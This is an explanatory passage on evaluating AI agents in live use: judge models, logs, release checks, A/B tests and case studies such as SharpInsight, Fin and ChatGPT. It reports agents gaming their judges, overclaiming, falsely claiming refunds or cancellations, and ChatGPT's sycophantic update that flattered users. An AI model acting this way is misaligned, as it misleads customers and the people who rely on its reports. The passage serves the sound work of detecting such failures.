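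Fixed checks can be wrong too. The default rating of 3 was a fixed rule, and so was the text-overlap test that failed correct quotations. Evaluators should let a check overrule a judge only if they have tested it on both good and bad work. Even then, the loop has to rely on the judge for some decisions, because a check that can reject a forbidden cancellation can't choose the clearer of two polite refusals.

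The airline can test whether that reliance is justified by asking its clerks to choose between the first and final drafts of 100 messages, without saying which is which. If the judge prefers the final draft in 90 pairs and the clerks prefer it in 85, revision is improving the messages. If the clerks prefer it in only 50, the agent has mostly learned to satisfy the judge.

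## Evaluation of agents in live use

Once the airline's agent starts serving real customers, nobody writes a reference solution for each conversation. The airline has to use logs, complaints and a few ratings to work out how well the agent is doing.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and found that 15 had no set of tasks with expected answers. Those teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and **A/B tests**, in which a company gives a new version to a random share of users and compares them with users who still have the old one. The researchers recruited many of the teams through their own contacts, so the share may differ elsewhere.

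### Late, missing and misleading evidence

Some outcomes become known only late. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues runs an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. The team learns about a mistake only from its consequences, such as a financial loss or a delay for a patient. Similarly, if the airline's agent falsely reports a cancellation, the customer may notice only weeks later, when no refund has arrived.

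Other outcomes are never recorded, because few people rate the replies they get. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of Google's coding assistant Cider Chat rated about 0.6% of its replies. In *UXBench* (2026), Hong, Zeng and colleagues found only 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese chat assistant. They also examined 2,000 complaints. When the assistant replied poorly to a complaint, the conversation ended immediately more than 83% of the time. The logs of those conversations don't show whether the user solved the problem.

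A company that counts silence as success will therefore overrate its agent. Fin, which makes a customer-service agent of the same name, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms it or if no human had to step in afterwards. Suppose the airline used the same rule for 1,000 conversations, and 500 customers confirmed that the agent helped, 250 left without saying anything and 250 went on to a clerk. It would report a resolution rate of 75%, but the true rate could be as low as 50%. Fin gives confirmed resolutions more weight for this reason.

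Models can look for signs of dissatisfaction in what users write, but they miss a lot. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to predict whether users had reacted well or badly to a reply, and all 26 overpredicted good reactions. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good reactions and 62% of the bad ones. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used labels from the users themselves, who were dissatisfied 17.8% of the time. Random guessing would therefore give an average precision of 17.8%. The best models scored up to 15 points higher, but most of the messages they flagged would still be false alarms.

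Logs also contain developers' tests of the agent and replies from a cache of saved answers. Both can make the agent look better or worse than it is.

### Ren and Ahn's study of SharpInsight

Ren and Ahn dealt with all of these problems in their November 2026 study of SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their team operates. The agent gives short answers, normal answers and long reports in Chinese.

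The evaluation first excluded 16.1% of the recorded turns (a turn is one request and its reply). These came from an internal test account and from clicks on suggested prompts, which often returned a saved report. Long reports from those clicks failed to complete 0.2% of the time, compared with 7.9% for real requests, so including them would have made the agent look more reliable. The remaining data covered 8,537 turns in 4,393 sessions by 1,136 users.

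Their measurement model treats each score as a combination of three things:

observed score = g(true performance) + judge's bias + random error

Here g is the judge's own scale, which rises with true performance but may differ from another judge's. The score exists only where somebody could observe the outcome. Ren and Ahn conclude from this that evaluators need more than one judge, because with only one, nobody could separate the judge's bias from the agent's performance. They also conclude that evaluators should remove test traffic before scoring, since an average that includes it describes no real group of users, and that they shouldn't count a missing outcome as a success, because users who fail silently are the first to leave.

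### Yes/no observations and fixed rules

Programs measured things like speed and delivery failures for every turn. For questions that need judgement, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 separately read 107 sessions. They answered yes/no questions instead of giving overall scores. For example, they judged whether a reply reached a conclusion or whether the user had to repeat a request. Fixed rules then combined the answers.

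The quality score is the share of applicable questions that a reply passes, or zero if the agent delivered nothing. Another rule sorts sessions into four groups:

| Outcome | Rule | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The user gave up or showed frustration | 13 |
| Struggled | The user had to repeat a request or otherwise repair the conversation | 34 |
| Censored | There was only one turn, with none of these signs | 46 |
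| Smooth | Everything else | 14 |

The outcome is unknown for 43% of these sessions, and a simpler method might have counted them as successes. Users' later behaviour helps determine some of the unknown outcomes. In the full data, 71.5% of single-turn sessions were followed by another visit, which may show whether the user had to ask again.

A question counts toward the results only if the two models' answers have a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of at least 0.60. The models agreed closely on whether a reply reached a conclusion (0.93) but not on whether the agent had overclaimed (0.21). Opus found 53 cases of overclaiming and Sonnet found 15, so Ren and Ahn dropped the question until they could define it better. This rule keeps unreliable answers out of the score, but it also excludes problems that are hard to judge, even serious ones, so an agent could start overclaiming more often without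 changing its score.

The two models agreed more when they answered separate questions than when they gave overall verdicts:

| What the models assessed | Measure of agreement | Overall verdict | Yes/no answers and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a reply | Intraclass correlation | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Outcome of a session | Kappa | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies as the judges see them, rather than from disagreement between judges. The gain for reply quality is small. Ren and Ahn also chose the questions by how well these two models agreed on them, which favors the yes/no method in this comparison.

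The main limitation is that this measures agreement between two models, not agreement with people. Both judges are Claude models, and if they share a bias, the live logs can't be used to detect it. Ren and Ahn plan to collect human labels next.

### How the evaluation corrected itself

Ren and Ahn's audits led to seven corrections, including these three:

| Problem | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
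| 13 of the 120 sampled sessions came from one internal account | Remove test traffic before sampling | 107 sessions, all from real users |
| 87% of matches for the Chinese word for "human" were part of the term for "AI" | Replace the search phrases | No matches left in the log |

| Users returned within a week more often after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%) | Leave out returns to repeat a request | 47.5% after a failure, 55.7% after a success |

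The correction described earlier gave the judges the full text of long reports instead of about 6% of it. Ren and Ahn also withdrew an earlier conclusion, that long reports were the agent's worst product, because the result depended on the method and the judge. They now describe the reports as complete in form but inconsistent when read in full. Most of their other quality scores still rely on shortened text, so Ren and Ahn don't rank the three kinds of answer.

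The last row shows that return visits, a popular business measure, can be misleading. A company that used them as a sign of satisfaction would have rewarded SharpInsight for failing. The corrected measure looks more sensible, but partly because it leaves out the visits that are more common after a failure. The uncertainty intervals for the two corrected figures also overlap.

### What the logs reveal

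Live logs show how failures affect people over time. SharpInsight failed to deliver on 3.6% of turns, but 10.3% of users experienced at least one failure. A benchmark of separate tasks would give only something like the per-turn rate. After a session that ended in failure, users repeated the request in their next session 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.4% after a success. They typically came back nine minutes after a failure and 18 hours after a success.

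The logs also contain requests that a benchmark's designers might not think of. Some users typed one or two characters and set off a report of more than ten thousand characters. Nothing had crashed, so ordinary technical monitoring would not have detected the problem. Ren and Ahn's checks flagged 55 of the 107 sessions that the models read, but the checks for technical failures flagged only six of those. Nobody has established how many of the other 49 had real problems.

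Causes are harder to identify. Normal answers that arrived within five seconds failed 38.7% of the time, while those that took between 10 and 120 seconds almost never failed. A fault probably produces an empty reply quickly, in which case making the agent wait would not help. Turns without a recorded "thinking" step also failed more often, but the missing step could be a result of the failure. Ren and Ahn caution that such patterns don't establish a cause, which would take a controlled experiment.

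### Testing the release check

Ren and Ahn want every new version of the agent to pass a set of checks before it reaches all users. To test the checks for false alarms, they randomly split the existing users into two halves 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any difference the checks reported was a false alarm.

A standard test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. Running seven tests explains only part of this, since seven independent tests with a 5% error rate would raise at least one false alarm about 30% of the time. The rate was high mainly because turns from the same user resemble each other, so a few heavy users could shift the average for one side of a split. Ren and Ahn then grouped the results by user and set the alarm thresholds using half of the splits. On the remaining splits, the false-alarm rate was 4.5%.

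A check that never raised an alarm would also pass this test, so they planted defects in one half of the users' logs. They blanked out answers, repeated requests, inserted unwanted text and increased response times, then ran the checks again. The table shows how large a defect had to be for the checks to catch it 80% of the time.

| Measure | Usual level | Smallest increase caught |
|---|---|---|
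| Failed turns | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Response time for normal answers | 40 seconds | 46% |
| Repeated requests | 13.6% | 18.1 points |
| Unprompted mentions of the operating company | 1.6% | 2.1 points |

The check is likely to detect a rise in the failure rate only if the rate nearly doubles. Detecting a rise half that size would take roughly four times as many users. The planted defects were also spread at random, whereas a real fault might affect only a few users and be harder to detect.

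Ren and Ahn propose three fixes to the agent, such as having it ask for clarification before starting a report from a very short prompt, but none had gone live.

Release checks also have to be quick enough to run often. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent at Meta whose 519-question benchmark takes about three hours per run. A fixed set of 200 questions, chosen to cover the full range of difficulty, estimated the full score to within 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.8 for a random set. An adaptive method that chose each question based on earlier answers came within 1.0 point, but the team chose fixed sets because they were simpler to operate. Reusing old results for questions whose answers rarely changed was less accurate for the same amount of work, which isn't surprising, since a release check is meant to detect changes.

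### From replayed conversations to real customers

Fin's developers test changes in stages. They first replay a few thousand past conversations through the current and new versions, and people and model judges compare the answers. In 2024, this kind of check stopped a release that gave the agent the full conversation instead of a summary. With more context, the agent began telling customers that it had processed refunds when it had no way to do so. Fixing this took about two months. People also checked the model judges by labelling a sample, and found that those assessing whether Fin followed its instructions had been too harsh and could have blocked good changes.

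A customer in a replayed conversation can't react to a new answer, so promising changes go to an A/B test. Fin first runs the new version without customers seeing it, then gives it to 1% of customers and increases the share if nothing goes wrong.

Simulated customers can react to an agent, so they offer an intermediate step before live use. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank compared models for its card-support agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In a live A/B test, the chosen model raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in customers' willingness to recommend the service. The simulations therefore found a good candidate, but they may also have ruled out better ones. The live test couldn't show this because the rejected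 models never reached customers.

Meta tried to predict the results of A/B tests before running them. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a model to estimate from an assistant's replies whether users would return within six hours. In 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests, the raw estimate pointed in the wrong direction 31 times, while a version adjusted using earlier tests never did. Most of the improvement came from accounting for whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. When both were in the same tier, the adjustment helped only a little, and that improvement could have been due to chance. The method also predicts engagement rather than correct answers, and SharpInsight's users show that people may return because an agent failed them.

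### Choosing what to measure in a live test

An A/B test can show that a change caused a difference, but the company still has to choose a measure that reflects good service. For example, an airline could raise its resolution rate by making clerks harder to reach. Fin has held back changes that improved resolution, because its judges found problems such as poor handoffs to human staff. *CARE* (2026), which describes another system for customer-service agents, uses satisfaction as the main live measure and the handoff rate as a secondary one, because passing a customer to a person is sometimes right.

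Experts can judge correctness in some cases where live use doesn't reveal it. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), experts reviewed 747 customer-support interactions and found at least one error in 25.9% of those handled by the control and 9.3% of those handled by the new agent. Satisfaction scores alone couldn't have shown this difference, because customers may be pleased with wrong advice until they act on it.

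High ratings from judges don't guarantee that a feature is useful either. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) tested written explanations for a video service's recommendations that judges had already rated highly. In a five-week test on tens of millions of members, the explanations increased viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2%, an effect too small for an airline with a few thousand customers to detect.

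### When tests miss what users notice

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests looked good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the offline and A/B results and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

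A larger A/B test might not have helped, because the fault improved the results being measured. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it believes these can favour agreeable answers. It now says it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when A/B results are good.

In early 2026, users complained about Anthropic's coding agent, but the company's internal tests found nothing wrong. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, told the agent to write less, and introduced a bug that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, partly because it appeared only in those sessions. An unrelated change to the display also hid it in most of Anthropic's own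 testing.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the same difficulty in 2025, when the company investigated only after weeks of increasingly frequent complaints and found three infrastructure bugs.

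Anthropic removed lines from its agent's instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests to find the effect of the instruction to write less. One of the tests showed a 3% drop. Developers can run the same kind of experiment on live traffic. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain describes a controlled test in which the coding company Cursor removed its agent's semantic search tool and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large collections of code.

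If the airline introduces a new model and a new refund policy in the same week and complaints rise, it may not be able to tell from its logs which change caused the rise. It could release them separately, or assign each one to customers at random and independently of the other. Either way, it would need to wait long enough for missing refunds to be noticed.
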